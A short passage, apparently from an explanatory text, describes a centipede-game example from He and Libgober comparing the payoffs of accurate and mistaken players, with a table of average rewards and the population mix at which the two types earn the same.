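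Their other main example is a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing increases the total reward, but a player who continues does badly if the other stops next. Two accurate players reason backwards from the end, so the game stops on the first turn. A mistaken player assumes that its opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn, so it keeps going until near the end. The table gives average rewards for a ten-turn version in which continuing adds 1 to the total, and a player who continues loses 2 if the other stops next.

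| Player | Against an accurate player | Against a mistaken player |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 5.5 |
| Mistaken | 3 | 4.5 |

Accurate players earn more against mistaken ones but earn nothing against each other. The two types earn the same when 75% of the population is mistaken, and the population tends to return to that mix. The mistaken players' advantage depends on being recognised, because an accurate player continues only when it knows that its opponent will. It also depends on the payoffs. In a variant where a player gets nothing whenever the other one stops, He and Libgober find that accurate players earn more whatever the mix.
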